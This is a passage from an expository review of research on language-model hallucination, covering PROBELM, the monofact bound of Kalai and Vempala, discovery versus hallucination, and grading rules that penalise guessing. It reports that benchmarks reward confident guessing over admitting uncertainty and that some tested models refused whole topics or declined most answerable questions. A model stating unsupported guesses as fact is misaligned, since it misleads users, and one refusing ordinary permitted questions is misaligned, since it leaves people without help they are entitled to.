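Step 3 is also doubtful, because two tests of one ability can disagree due to noise or because a model handles one test's format badly. The strongest evidence for separate abilities is the comparison between LLaMA-7B and OLMo-7B, which Yuan and colleagues do not single out. The two models scored almost the same on HellaSwag (76.2 and 75.7), and LLaMA-7B was ahead on ARC, but LLaMA-7B scored nearly 12 points lower than OLMo-7B on the same *PROBELM* items. Its older training data are unlikely to be the reason, since it was also 11 points behind on the 2020 items, which both models' training periods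 cover. LLaMA-7B may be worse at judging plausibility than its knowledge would suggest, or ranking by perplexity may suit it badly.

The conclusion could still be right, since a student can memorise a textbook without being able to work out anything that is not in it. A direct test would check both abilities on the same item. It would first test whether a model can recall that Marcelo plays in Spain and that Brazilians may apply after two years, and then whether it ranks "Spanish" first. If models often passed the first check and failed the second, that would show they can recall facts without being able to draw inferences from them.

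### The next change as the most plausible one

Step 1 depends on Yuan and colleagues' assumption that the most plausible option is the change Wikidata recorded next. They argue that the near future is more predictable than the distant future, and that Bayesian inference, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, supports this assumption.

In Bayesian inference, learning that an event happened raises its probability to 1 for anyone who learns it, but does not change how probable it was on the earlier evidence. For example, "manner of death" is one of the 71 relations, and for almost anyone the most likely value is natural causes. If the database adds that an actor died in an accident, the benchmark marks "accident" as the most plausible option. A model that ranks natural causes first then loses the point, even though it judged the earlier evidence correctly.

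Zhangdie Yuan and Andreas Vlachos, two of the benchmark's five authors, later argued against a similar assumption. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) consider a model asked whether OpenAI will release GPT-6 in 2025. If the available news justifies a probability of 55%, a model that answers 100% is overconfident even if the release happens. They write that the outcome does not represent the belief that was justified at the earlier date, so they compare models with the combined estimate of human forecasters. The paper mentions *PROBELM* only briefly, as a test that does not examine how models reason under uncertainty, and does not apply this objection to it.

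The objection is weaker for an average over hundreds of items than for any single one. Ranking the options by their correct probabilities would, in the long run, put the true change first more often than any other method. A worse judge could outscore someone who knew those probabilities only by luck, but unlikely outcomes would still limit even this perfect judge's accuracy. Pythia-2.8B's 53.4% would be excellent if the most likely option came true 60% of the time on average, since a perfect judge would then have an accuracy of 60%, but it would be poor if that option came true 95% of the time. Yuan and colleagues describe the scores as low, but without an estimate of this limit it is unclear how low they are.

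People could supply an estimate by rating how plausible each option is. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) describes such a check on everyday questions. For more than 20% of the questions sampled, the answer people rated most plausible was not the one the benchmark counted as correct. Raters for *PROBELM* would need to know about coaches, elections and obscure films as of a past date, so the check would cost more.

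The near-future argument also holds for only some of the models. Yuan and colleagues say they used the changes immediately after each model's cutoff, which is true for GPT-2 and BLOOM. But the items for Pythia begin seven months after its training data end, those for OLMo eight months, and those for LLaMA fifteen months. They reply that the benchmark remains relevant as long as the training data end before the test period. That condition ensures that the items are new to the model, but it does not ensure that they are the next changes after the cutoff, as their assumption about plausibility requires.

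They also answer two other objections. The first is that comparing successive copies of a database treats the world as a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the present one. They reply that a language model has learned about a long stretch of history and can draw on all of it. The second is that several options may be plausible, as Spanish and Portuguese both are for Marcelo. They reply that the benchmark allows for this and offers ten alternatives instead of COPA's one. Adding alternatives makes lucky guesses rarer, but it also makes it more likely that one of them is as plausible as the recorded change.

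### Old facts and true alternatives

Volunteers can add a fact to Wikidata long after it became true. The list of event relations includes "place of birth", although a person's birthplace never changes, and a new entry for it may well concern someone born decades earlier. The same is true of "educated at" and of "narrative location", which gives the place where a novel or film is set.

The manual filter removes relations that do not describe events, but it does not check when each event happened. Yuan and colleagues say that the benchmark is meant to cover "unknown or unrecorded events", so an old fact missing from Wikidata could count as unrecorded. But a birthplace missing from Wikidata may be in a newspaper article in the model's training data. In that case, a low perplexity shows that the model memorized the fact, and the item belongs in an ordinary test of factual knowledge.

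The dates in the table of models don't guarantee that a model had not seen a fact, because they come from the Wikipedia copies in the training data, and other text may run to a different date. *LLMLagBench* found that most models' knowledge dropped off at one or two points in time, and that Mixtral-8x22B's dropped off at three. OLMo's developers published its training data, so someone testing that model could search the data for each fact and exclude the ones that appear.

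Some of the alternatives may also be true. Yuan and colleagues say that none of them is factual, but the printed algorithm has no step that removes objects the subject already has, such as Brazilian citizenship for Marcelo. Even a check against Wikidata would miss facts that volunteers have not yet entered. This matters little for "place of death", which has only one correct value, but a great deal for languages spoken, past employers and former clubs. If the database adds French to the languages of a Belgian politician, and English is among the alternatives, a model that ranks English first is probably right about the politician but still loses the point, because the benchmark makes the closed-world assumption about an incomplete database.

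### What a ranking by perplexity rewards

Small models of the kind tested here often fail to follow instructions, which is a good reason to rank options by perplexity instead of asking a model which is most plausible. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues (2024) also found that text probabilities measured plausibility more reliably than prompting did, even in models trained to follow instructions.

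But the options in their comparison may differ from those in *PROBELM*, where an item usually compares eleven names, some much more common than others. A famous club has a low perplexity in almost any sentence about football, whichever player it is about. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* defines plausibility by how likely an event is in the world, not in text.

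Averaging makes perplexity comparable between long and short texts, but it causes a further distortion. In an invented example, suppose that after "Marcelo's country of citizenship is" a model gives "Ireland" a probability of 1/50 and "Bosnia" a probability of 1/200, and that after "Bosnia" it gives "and" and "Herzegovina" 0.9 each. Ireland is then about five times as likely as Bosnia and Herzegovina. If each word is one token and the five opening words have a perplexity of 20 on their own, the full sentence has a perplexity of about 23 with "Ireland" and 13 with "Bosnia and Herzegovina". The less likely country ranks higher because two of its three words are easy to predict, which lowers the average. Models also divide names into tokens in different ways, so the distortion can favour different options in different models.

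Some of the published scores suggest that one strong alternative often ranks above the true change. On the questions from 2023, BLOOM-7B ranked the true change first only 8.5% of the time, slightly less than chance, but its mean reciprocal rank was 38.9%, well above the 27.5% expected by chance. When the true change was not first, its reciprocal rank averaged 0.33, equivalent to third place, compared with 0.20 for a random order. A very common name among the alternatives would produce this pattern, but the published averages are not enough to tell whether that was the cause.

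A tester could easily separate the effect of a country's name from the effect of knowledge about Marcelo by replacing him with an invented footballer, such as Edivardo Lumes, and ranking the same eleven countries again. If Spain ranked just as high for Lumes, the model would have been responding to how common or predictable the country's name is. If Spain ranked high only for Marcelo, the model would be using something it had learned about him, though that might only be word association.

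### No scores for current models

Nobody seems to have published *PROBELM* scores for models released in 2025 or 2026. The results above cover models with at most seven billion parameters and are weak evidence about what current systems can do. The existing items are also too old for current models because they end in December 2023.

New items would be easy to make, because Yuan and colleagues automated most of the construction and designed it to accept newer copies of Wikidata. Scoring would be harder, because it requires the probability that a model assigns to text it did not write, and companies that offer their models only as an online service often do not reveal this. A tester could use models with published weights, or ask a closed model to rank the options in words. Current models follow instructions far better than GPT-2 did, but these rankings would not be directly comparable with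 the 2024 scores.

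## Why models state plausible falsehoods

A model that predicts text well can state plausible falsehoods even if everything in its training data is true. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved a version of this claim in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna", because people do write such sentences. But if a program makes up whole sentences of this kind, most will be false. The person, dish, place and day may each be ordinary, but that person probably did not eat that dish there on that day.

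### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala call any plausible piece of information a *factoid*. A true factoid is a *fact* and a false one is a *hallucination*, judged against the truth rather than a document or database. In their simplified setting, the training data are n documents drawn independently at random from an unchanging source of text. Each document contains at most one factoid, every factoid in the documents is true, and the model writes without a prompt.

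Some facts that the source could state will not appear in a sample of n documents. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next document would state one of these facts. It depends on how many there are and how often people would write them.

Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate it in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. Kalai and Vempala call this estimate the *monofact* rate:

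MF = (number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data) / n

Suppose a sample contains ten statements of birthdays. Five give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two give the birthdays of two different village mayors. Two of the ten statements give a fact that appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next statement gives a new fact is 20%. To see why, suppose we remove one statement at random and treat it as the next draw. Its fact is missing from the other nine only if it is a mayor's birthday, which happens two times in ten.

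The same reasoning works in symbols. A fact that the source states with probability p appears exactly once in n draws with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n and adding up over all facts gives

expected MF = Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1)

which, as *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, also notes, is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws. Ten statements are too few for a good estimate, but the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

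### The bound

Calibration usually means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and Vempala adapt the idea to writing. They call a model calibrated if, for every probability, the factoids that the model writes with that probability have the same average probability in the source. For example, if a model writes certain factoids with a probability of one in a million each, the source must also state them with an average probability of one in a million. Two sentences with the same content count as one factoid.

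Calibration is a weak requirement. A model that gave every factoid the same probability would meet it, much as a weather forecaster can be calibrated by announcing the yearly average chance of rain every day. *Miscalibration* measures how far a model falls short of calibration, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%, provided that the facts are "regular", a condition explained below:

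hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

The hallucination rate is the probability that the model writes a false factoid. The term with 300 is small if false factoids far outnumber true ones. The last term allows for sampling error and is 0.007 for a million documents.

The formal version lets the reader choose the probability of failure, δ:

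g(H) ≥ MF − Mis(g, p) − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

For each factoid, g is the model's probability and p is the source's. H is the set of hallucinations, and there are at most e^(−s) facts for every hallucination. Setting δ to 0.01 gives the 300 and about 6.2/√n, and the simpler version rounds the 6.2 up.

The proof combines four observations:

1. By the Good–Turing estimate, the missing mass is close to MF.
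2. A calibrated model gives unseen factoids, taken together, about as much probability as the source does.
3. Every statement in the training data is true, so every hallucination is an unseen factoid.
4. Few unseen factoids are true and the model cannot tell which, so nearly all the probability it gives them falls on false ones.

Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound can't be much higher. They describe a program that repeats facts from its training data most of the time and picks an unseen factoid at random with probability MF. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is at most MF.

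### A million unseen statements

This example is invented and does not come from Kalai and Vempala. Suppose that 20% of the sampled facts appear once, so about 20% of the probability belongs to unseen facts. Suppose also that 1,000 of 1,000,000 unseen factoids are true, and the model cannot distinguish them from the false ones. About 20% of a calibrated model's output then consists of unseen factoids, of which 99.9% are false on average, so its average hallucination rate is about 19.98%.

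The published guarantee is weaker than this average. With 1,000 facts and 999,000 possible hallucinations, the term with 300 is about 0.3, so the bound falls below zero. A monofact rate of 20% guarantees some hallucination at 99% confidence only if falsehoods outnumber facts by more than 1,500 to one. False claims about lunches easily exceed that ratio, because there are so many combinations of people, dishes, places and days, but birthdays have only 364 wrong dates for each right one.

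The example also depends on the model's inability to tell which factoids are true. Kalai and Vempala formalize this with two *regularity* assumptions: given the training data, every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true, and the source is expected to state each one equally often. If both held exactly, nobody could rank unseen statements by plausibility better than at random. "Marcelo is Spanish" would be no more likely to turn out to be true than "Marcelo is Chinese", and a model could do well on *PROBELM* only by luck.

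Suppose it does fail, and evidence multiplies some unseen statements' odds of being true by 100. Their odds rise from 1:999 to 100:999, so the share that is true rises from 0.1% to 100/1,099, or about 9%. The table gives the result for other strengths of evidence.

| Evidence multiplies the odds by | Share of statements that are true | Statements to check for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.1% | 1,000 |
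| 10 | 1.0% | 101 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.1 |

Even with fairly strong evidence, then, most plausible statements can be false. The statements in the third row would be very useful to a chemist, who would need about 11 experiments for each discovery instead of 1,000. They would be much less useful to someone who wanted facts, because a model that limited its guesses to them would lower its overall hallucination rate only from 19.98% to 18.2%. Marcelo's case was easier because there are only about 200 countries to choose from, so a guess was more likely to be right even before considering any evidence.

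Kalai and Vempala also prove a version with a looser regularity condition, in which the most likely unseen factoid may be up to r times as likely as the average one. The term with 300 is then r times as large. In the example with 9% true, r is about 91, and falsehoods would have to outnumber facts by more than 136,000 to one before the bound guaranteed anything. So the theorem is still useful when some factoids are more plausible than others, but only for kinds of information with an enormous number of false possibilities.

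### Birthdays, sums and citizenships

Kalai and Vempala limit the theorem to *arbitrary* facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as a person's birthday or what someone ate last Tuesday. *Systematic* facts follow from rules. A model that has learned how numbers work can correctly state that 572 is less than 120,523, even if nobody has ever written it down. The theorem gives no reason to expect errors on systematic facts.

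Many facts are partly systematic. Kalai and Vempala leave out people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day, because such people are too predictable for the theorem. They add that if there were many of these "predictable eaters", r would be too large for the bound to be useful, and models might hallucinate less.

Citizenship is more predictable than a birthday but less predictable than the answer to a sum. A person's birthplace, parents and years of residence rule out some citizenships and make others likely, but the law does not determine whether someone who qualifies will apply.

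Models do learn partial patterns like these. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, a 2025 paper on hallucination detection, describes experiments with training data in which a person's surname determined another attribute with a chosen probability. When that probability was high, models tended to give the matching attribute even for people who were not in the training data. Methods for detecting hallucinations also became less accurate as the link grew stronger. A model might similarly call Edivardo Lumes, the invented left-back, Brazilian because his name sounds Portuguese, which would be a reasonable guess for a real player with that name.

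The theorem does not explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Most publications are listed in several places, so Kalai and Vempala expect few of them to appear only once in the training data. They suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else.

### Writing statements and judging them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". It begins with an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

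Their argument connects writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test, which they call Is-It-Valid, in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the source and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can serve as the judge. If E is the set of plausible errors and |E| is their number, a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

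error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes an error, and |V| is the number of valid statements. Here δ is a form of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total that the source gives them.

The model can misjudge an item in two ways. It can place an error above the threshold, which means it gives the error substantial probability and will sometimes write it. It can also place a valid statement below the threshold. The source then gives some probability to the region below the threshold, so a calibrated model must too. Valid statements there can take up at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because each gets no more than 1/|E|, and the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up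 half of the test.

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements people write are about birthdays missing from the training data. A model that cannot recognise the right dates misjudges 20% of the valid half of the test, or 10% of all items. Doubling this gives 20%, which equals the missing mass. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%.

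For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues then derive a bound from the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. It replaces the 300 in the 2024 bound with a 2, so it gives a guarantee for birthdays, where the 2024 bound gave none at 99% confidence. Its sampling term is larger, at (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. If N is 100 million and 20% of the examples are about birthdays that appear once, a perfectly calibrated model will, with 99% confidence, give wrong dates at least 18% of the time.

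Errors can also come from a poor model rather than a lack of information. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and found the single D. Reasoning would not reveal an unrecorded birthday, however. By contrast, models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong because the capitals appear so often in the training data, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the paper.

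### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The "must" in the 2024 paper's title overstates the result. Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. The 2025 paper's counterexample is a program that looks up answers in a fixed list, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when uncertain.

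The bounds matter most for *base models*, which developers have trained only to predict text. Such training favours calibration, because if a base model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, adjusting their total probability would improve its predictions. Later training can reduce both hallucination and calibration, although tests that reward guessing work against this. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This suggests that later training can reduce calibration, but calibration on multiple-choice questions differs from the kind in the theorem. Kalai and Vempala say the theorem's kind may be impossible to compute for many models.

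Poor calibration does not prevent hallucination by itself. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it writes something absent from its training data. Under the same assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, they prove that

average hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/|U|)

where K is the largest possible number of facts and |U| is the number of unseen statements. Calibration does not appear in this formula. However a model distributes its probability, it can avoid hallucination only by saying less that is new.

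The proof relies heavily on regularity, the assumption that no unseen statement is more likely to be true than another. If that holds and nearly all unseen statements are false, then nearly every new statement a model writes will be false, almost by definition. The theorem does not establish how far real information departs from regularity, which is the important question.

Das and Srivastava also point out that the framework defines a fact as any statement the source could produce. A true statement that would never appear in Wikipedia is therefore a hallucination for a model trained only on Wikipedia. Kalai and Vempala anticipate this objection and say that they could define facts separately from the source, which would only complicate the notation. The assumption that the world never changes is harder to remove. The framework has no way to represent a statement like "Marcelo is a Spanish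 citizen", which was false on 25 July and true on 26 July.

The 2024 guarantee also assumes that the source would state every unseen factoid equally often. Without this assumption, the guarantee weakens as the training data grow and eventually disappears. Das and Srivastava remove this dependence on the amount of data, but their replacement divides the missing mass by K + 1, where K is the number of facts. With a missing mass of 20% and 1,000 facts, the guaranteed hallucination rate is at most 0.02%, which is too low to be a practical concern.

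*No Free Lunch* (2024) studies what one must assume about the set of facts for a model to be able to learn without hallucinating, instead of using what it calls "ad-hoc constraints". Das and Srivastava suggest feedback as another approach. If people check a model's new statements and retrain it on the results, it may be able to keep saying new things while hallucinating less.

### Tests on films and biographies

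Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether hallucination rises with the monofact rate. They began with simple models that predict each item in a list only from the item before it. The training data were 10,000 film records, each naming an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A model hallucinated if it combined these items into a false record, such as one with the wrong director for *Dune: Part Two*.

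Miao and Kearns controlled how often each record appeared. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so a hallucination rate below the monofact rate does not contradict the theorem.

Miao and Kearns also trained four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models again hallucinated less when the monofact rate was lower. In one experiment on the smallest model, T5-Small, 27.65% of the facts appeared once. Two thirds of the way through training, they began repeating 5% of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose and hallucination fell by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas without the repetition it would have continued to improve slowly.

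Late repetition helped both T5 models but made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more, while early repetition reduced hallucination in GPT-2 by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship between monofacts, miscalibration and hallucination varied considerably between models, so they treat the theorem as a qualitative guide. Their results support the direction it predicts but can't be used to calculate a current chatbot's hallucination rate from its training data.

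One proposed explanation is that repetition works by making the model favour the facts it knows best. It may also make the model bring up the repeated facts too often. A model that mostly states familiar facts has fewer chances to state an unknown one.

### The same theory applied to discovery

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to these unknown facts. It defines a discovery as a true statement that is absent from the training data, so discoveries and hallucinations both come from the unseen part of the model's output. It shows that Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave almost no probability for discovery, because under them no unseen statement can be much more likely to be true than the others.

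Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore divide the unseen statements into two groups. The *frontier* contains candidates that the training data make plausible without settling, each with a probability of truth between α and β. All other unseen statements remain regular, as in the original theory. On 25 July, "Marcelo will become Spanish" would have belonged to the frontier and "Marcelo will become Chinese" to the rest. Within the frontier,

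α/(1 − α) ≤ expected discoveries / expected hallucinations ≤ β/(1 − β)

If every candidate has a 9.1% chance of being true, as in the earlier example, the model makes about one discovery for every ten hallucinations. If every candidate has a 50% chance, the ratio is one to one.

They also derive limits on how much a model discovers. Leaving out the small sampling terms, and assuming that the model's calibration does not mix frontier candidates with facts it has seen, these are

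α × (1 − ρ) × (MF − miscalibration) ≤ expected rate of discovery ≤ β × (MF + miscalibration)

where ρ is the share of the model's unseen output that falls outside the frontier. For a perfectly calibrated model with a monofact rate of 20%, a 9.1% chance of truth for each candidate and half of its unseen output in the frontier, the rate of discovery would be between 0.9% and 1.8%. More monofacts would raise both limits, but they would also leave room for more hallucinations.

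Uzunoglu and colleagues gave two models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and a description of a crystal's structure that did not reveal its composition. The models had to name the exact formula. Both had training cutoffs in mid-2024. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a materials database, and the test formulas first appeared in a September 2025 copy. A second task was to find a single change to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of gene activity.

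Discovery rose with the monofact rate in both tasks and for both models. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the formulas when no training example counted as a monofact, 22.5% when half did and 27.8% when all did. On unseen materials from the same database copy as the training data, hallucinations increased along with discoveries. Training the model on the same examples three or five times worsened calibration at high monofact rates, and discovery no longer rose with the monofact rate.

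These experiments do not test the theorem directly, because "monofact" has a different meaning in them. In the materials task, a monofact is a set of elements that appears in only one training example. Water and hydrogen peroxide both consist of hydrogen and oxygen, so if both are in the training data, neither is a monofact, even if each appears once. A higher monofact rate might therefore help simply because the model sees a greater variety of elements. Uzunoglu and colleagues checked this by fixing the number of different sets at 5,000, and discovery still rose.

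The Good–Turing estimate requires a random sample, but the researchers selected examples to produce each monofact rate. The rate therefore does not estimate the missing mass, which is how much of the wider field is absent from the collection. The experiments are good evidence that training on more one-off examples can help a model find unfamiliar materials, but weaker evidence that missing mass is the reason.

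The scoring also counts a formula as a discovery only if it exactly matches the recorded one. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that a different formula might meet all the requirements. Their test would count such a formula as a hallucination, even if a chemist could make the material and confirm its properties.

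## Scoring guesses and admissions of ignorance

A model that cannot determine the answer to a question can give a guess, a guess labeled as one, or a reply such as "I don't know". Developers adjust their models to do well on tests, so how tests score these replies affects which ones users get.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a user asks who the mayor of a certain village is. The model's training data include the names of three candidates in the last election but end before the vote. Information about the campaign in the data justifies a 40% chance for one candidate, Rosa Lind, and less for each of the others. The model could make a flat guess, "Rosa Lind". It could admit that it doesn't know. Or it could mark its guess by saying that it doesn't know who won but thinks Lind is the most likely winner, at about 40%.

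### The same guess under different rules

Right-or-wrong grading gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. A guess with a 40% chance of being right therefore earns 0.4 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. In the tenth, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, and judging by its instructions, it might rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

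They propose that testers state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points, so the guess about Lind has an expected score of 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4. (The preprint gives the penalty at 75% as 2, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.) With a threshold of 30%, an error costs about 0.43 points and the same guess would earn 0.14 on average, so the model should answer.

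Exams for people have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues give the American SAT, which once did so, and India's entrance examination for engineering colleges as examples. They want testers to announce the penalty and build it into the benchmarks that developers already care about, because a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh dozens of popular ones that reward guessing. Announcing the penalty also makes the test fairer. If it is secret, a model's score depends partly on whether its usual level of caution happens to suit the penalty, whereas a model told the penalty can adapt to it.

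A threshold still gives the model only two choices, answering or abstaining. The *Brier score* lets it state a probability, q, and measures the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right depends only on how uncertain the answer is. The second is zero only if the model states the correct probability. For Lind, saying 40% gives an expected loss of 0.24 and claiming certainty gives 0.60.

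If the Brier score is used alone, a model that chooses its own answer can get a loss of zero by naming someone who is certainly not the mayor and stating a probability of 0%. A tester can prevent this by subtracting the Brier loss from the right-or-wrong mark. A guess with an honestly stated probability p then scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which is 0.16 for Lind, and naming an impossible mayor at 0% scores zero.

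| Rule | Flat guess | "I don't know" | Guess marked as 40% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 if the grader accepts the name as an answer, otherwise 0 |
| Threshold of 50% (an error costs 1) | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 if the grader accepts the name as an answer, otherwise 0 |
| Threshold of 75% (an error costs 3) | −1.4 | 0 | −1.4 if the grader accepts the name as an answer, otherwise 0 |
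| Brier loss (lower is better) | 0.60 | No score | 0.24 |
| Right-or-wrong mark minus Brier loss | −0.2 | 0 | 0.16 |

The table counts a guess stated without a hedge as a claim of certainty. Only the last rule scores a hedged guess higher than declining to answer, and declining to answer higher than an unhedged guess.

### Two models that change places

*HalluLens*, published by Bang and colleagues in April 2025, defines hallucination relative to a model's training data and is built around three tasks. It tested 13 models from 2024, so its scores don't describe newer models.

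For the first task, PreciseWikiQA, a language model writes 5,000 short questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951, using Wikipedia pages that range from well connected to obscure. It writes new questions for each evaluation so that developers can't train on them. Since the models being tested were presumably trained on Wikipedia, Bang and colleagues count declining to answer as a fault, which they call a "false refusal" and report separately from wrong answers.

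The first three rows below are their results for OpenAI's GPT-4o and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The other rows are calculated from those, with scores per 100 questions.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 4.1% | 56.8% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 52.6% | 31.6% |
| Wrong, out of answers given | 45.2% | 26.8% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 43.3% | 11.6% |
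| Score if an error costs 1 point | 9.3 | 20.0 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | −77.3 | −3.2 |

GPT-4o scores much higher than Llama if only correct answers count, but Llama scores higher under either penalty. The models' knowledge is the same in every row. However, the instructions didn't mention a penalty, and GPT-4o might have declined more often if they had.

The second task, LongWiki, asks for at least a paragraph on subjects such as the effects of a cyclone on Réunion. A checker found support in Wikipedia for 71% of GPT-4o's claims and 38% of Mistral Nemo's, the lowest share of any model tested. Bang and colleagues also measure how close each answer comes to 32 supported claims, so that a model can't score well by writing only a few safe sentences.

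### Questions about things that do not exist

The third task from Bang and colleagues, NonExistentRefusal, has 9,950 questions about invented things. For 8,000 of them, the researchers recombined words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, producing names like "Penapis lusitanica", and checked that the new names were not in the source databases. For the rest, language models made up businesses, events and products, including the Storyhouse bookshop, and web searches confirmed that nothing by those names existed. A model fails a question if its answer treats the thing as real.

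| Model | Accepted recombined names | Accepted made-up businesses, events and products | Declined PreciseWikiQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% |

All 13 models accepted recombined names more often than made-up businesses, events and products. A low acceptance rate is hard to interpret because a model may simply decline most questions, as the last column shows. Llama 3.1 8B rarely described something nonexistent, but it also declined five out of six questions about real things. Google's Gemma models refused every question about an invented medicine because they refused to discuss medicines at all. General reluctance doesn't fully explain the results, though. Claude 3 Sonnet declined answerable questions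 as often as the largest Llama but accepted five times as many recombined names.

A guess can fail this test even if the model marks it as uncertain. Asked about the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei", a Claude model described it as a flowering plant native to Mexico and added that this was about all it could confidently say. Bang and colleagues note that Claude models often express such uncertainty while accepting that the thing exists, which still counts as a failure. A person might have made the same guess, because botanists have named real plants *brandegeei* in honour of T. S. Brandegee, who collected in Mexico. The model's mistake was to state the guess as a fact about a species it had no record of.

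Models guess more on some kinds of question than on others. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters about invented subjects, using 200 questions for each of 15 relations. They counted any specific answer as a hallucination. The models' answers included the United States as the location of the invented Tedoso Hall, Scorpius as the constellation of a nonexistent star, and Golan Vekstein as the chief executive of an imaginary company. The instructions asked for "a single short phrase", which may have discouraged models from explaining that they didn't know.

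Lu and colleagues suspected that models guess more readily when a simple formula connects a subject to its answer. For every relation, they took real pairs, such as landmarks and their countries, and fitted

o = Ws + b

where s is the model's internal list of numbers for the subject, o is its list for the answer, W is a table of weights and b is a constant shift. They then measured how well the formula worked on pairs they had held back. The better it worked, the more often models invented an answer for an unknown subject instead of declining, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84 across the four models. The suggested reason is that such a formula produces an answer for any subject, including one the model has never met. Lu and colleagues say that this is not direct evidence of a cause. Relations also differ in how many answers are possible, and their checks do not fully rule out that explanation.

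A judge with web access also checked whether wrong answers were plausible, but only for questions about real subjects. An answer counted as plausible if it was a real thing of the right type. Relations that fitted the formula better had a larger share of plausible wrong answers, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.82.

This sense of "plausible" is narrow because it covers only whether a model picked from the right category. Nike counts as a plausible maker of the iISO flash shoe, a camera fitting, because Nike is a real company that makes products. "Salomon Menuhin" counts as an implausible father for the violinist Yehudi Menuhin because no publicly known person has that name, even though a shared surname is good evidence of family. A well-supported guess can therefore be scored as implausible.

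### What a 59% hallucination rate means

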